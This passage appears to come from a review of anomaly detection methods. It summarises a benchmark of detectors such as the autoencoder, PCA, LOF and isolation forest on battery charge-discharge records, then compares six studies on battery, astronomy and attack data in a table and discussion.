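Some battery faults lead to overheating and fire, so a missed anomaly can be dangerous. In *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods*, Pang, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) compared 15 methods on battery charge and discharge records. Their main data set covers 46 lithium-ion cells with an average of 845 cycles each. They labelled each cycle by hand as normal or anomalous, and trained the detectors on data that still contained the anomalies.

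A faulty cycle often has a run of unusual readings that overlap with readings from normal cycles. Pang and colleagues therefore rescaled the readings and summarised each cycle by two numbers: the largest jump in voltage and the largest jump in capacity between consecutive measurements. A complicated fault then appears as a point with an extreme value, which is much easier to detect.

With default settings, the autoencoder and PCA performed best across all measures. The isolation forest had recall above 0.95 but lower precision. Local outlier factor (LOF) and nearest-neighbour distance were among the methods furthest from the target of 0.95 on every measure.

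Tuning removed much of this difference. Pang and colleagues used the labels of 23 cells to find good settings, then applied the averages of those settings to the other 23 cells. LOF, nearest-neighbour distance, PCA and the autoencoder then all performed well. The isolation forest again had high recall but lower precision.

They also tried choosing settings without labels. For each setting, they removed the cycles that the detector flagged and fitted a regression model to the rest. Removing real anomalies makes the remaining cycles more consistent, so the regression error drops sharply, whereas removing normal cycles lowers it only slightly. They therefore chose settings that gave a low regression error while keeping as many cycles as possible. LOF and nearest-neighbour distance improved a lot, although most detectors did worse than with labels. PCA and the autoencoder were the most reliable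 choices without labels.

The autoencoder's success here is weak evidence that it would work on more complex data. It had little to compress with only two input features, and its decision boundary looked very similar to PCA's. Pang and colleagues had already largely separated faults from normal cycles when they designed the features.

The way they rescaled and thresholded the scores could also affect recall. For their maps of the results, they rescaled each detector's scores to run from 0 to 1 and flagged any cycle above 0.7. Suppose normal cycles have a LOF of 1 and two faults have values of 10 and 40. After rescaling, the smaller fault scores only (10 − 1)/(40 − 1) = 0.23, so the rule misses it even though LOF ranks it above every normal cycle. An isolation forest's scores cannot exceed 1, so one extreme fault is less likely to push another below the threshold.

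Batteries also lose capacity as they age, so a capacity that would be abnormal in a new cell may be normal after several hundred cycles. For a second data set, from solid-state cells, Pang and colleagues used both cycle number and capacity to compute a Mahalanobis distance. A low capacity early in a cell's life then gets a higher score than the same capacity later. Without the cycle number, gradual ageing could cause more and more false alarms.

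### Comparing results between studies

The six studies differ in how they identified anomalies, which detectors they compared and what they measured.

| Study | Source of the anomaly labels | Detectors | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman and colleagues | Simulation | Autoencoder, one-class SVM, LOF, k-means | AUROC |
| Rasyidi and colleagues | Labelled attacks | Autoencoders, isolation forest on codes | AUROC |
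| Iskandarli and colleagues | Spectra and the researchers' judgement | Three autoencoders | Recall and purity |
| Quispe-Huaynasi and colleagues | Catalogues and inspection of flagged stars | Autoencoder | Candidates kept at each threshold |
| Liang and colleagues | Hubble images; spectra for redshift errors | Four classical detectors and others | Recall and cost |
| Pang and colleagues | Labels assigned by hand | Autoencoder, isolation forest, LOF, PCA and others | Recall, precision and F1 |

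Only the exoplanet and battery studies compare reconstruction error with classical detectors on the same inputs. The autoencoder was among the best detectors on the battery data, but it did worse than k-means and the one-class SVM on exoplanet data with realistic noise. The exoplanet study used clean training data with 52 noisy features, while the battery study used contaminated data with two carefully designed features, so neither result is enough to predict which detector would do best on another problem.

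Rankings also changed within individual studies. As the noise rose from 10 to 50 ppm, LOF fell from second-best to worst of the four methods applied directly to the spectra. On the galaxies, it was barely useful for finding blends but nearly the best method for finding redshift errors. On the batteries, it matched the autoencoder after tuning.

These studies are more informative about the burden of using a detector. The sky-alert study reports how many objects people had to inspect each day. The battery and galaxy studies show why the right threshold depends on the application. A false alarm about a battery usually means someone has to look at a cycle again, whereas a false alarm about a galaxy removes a usable galaxy from the survey.
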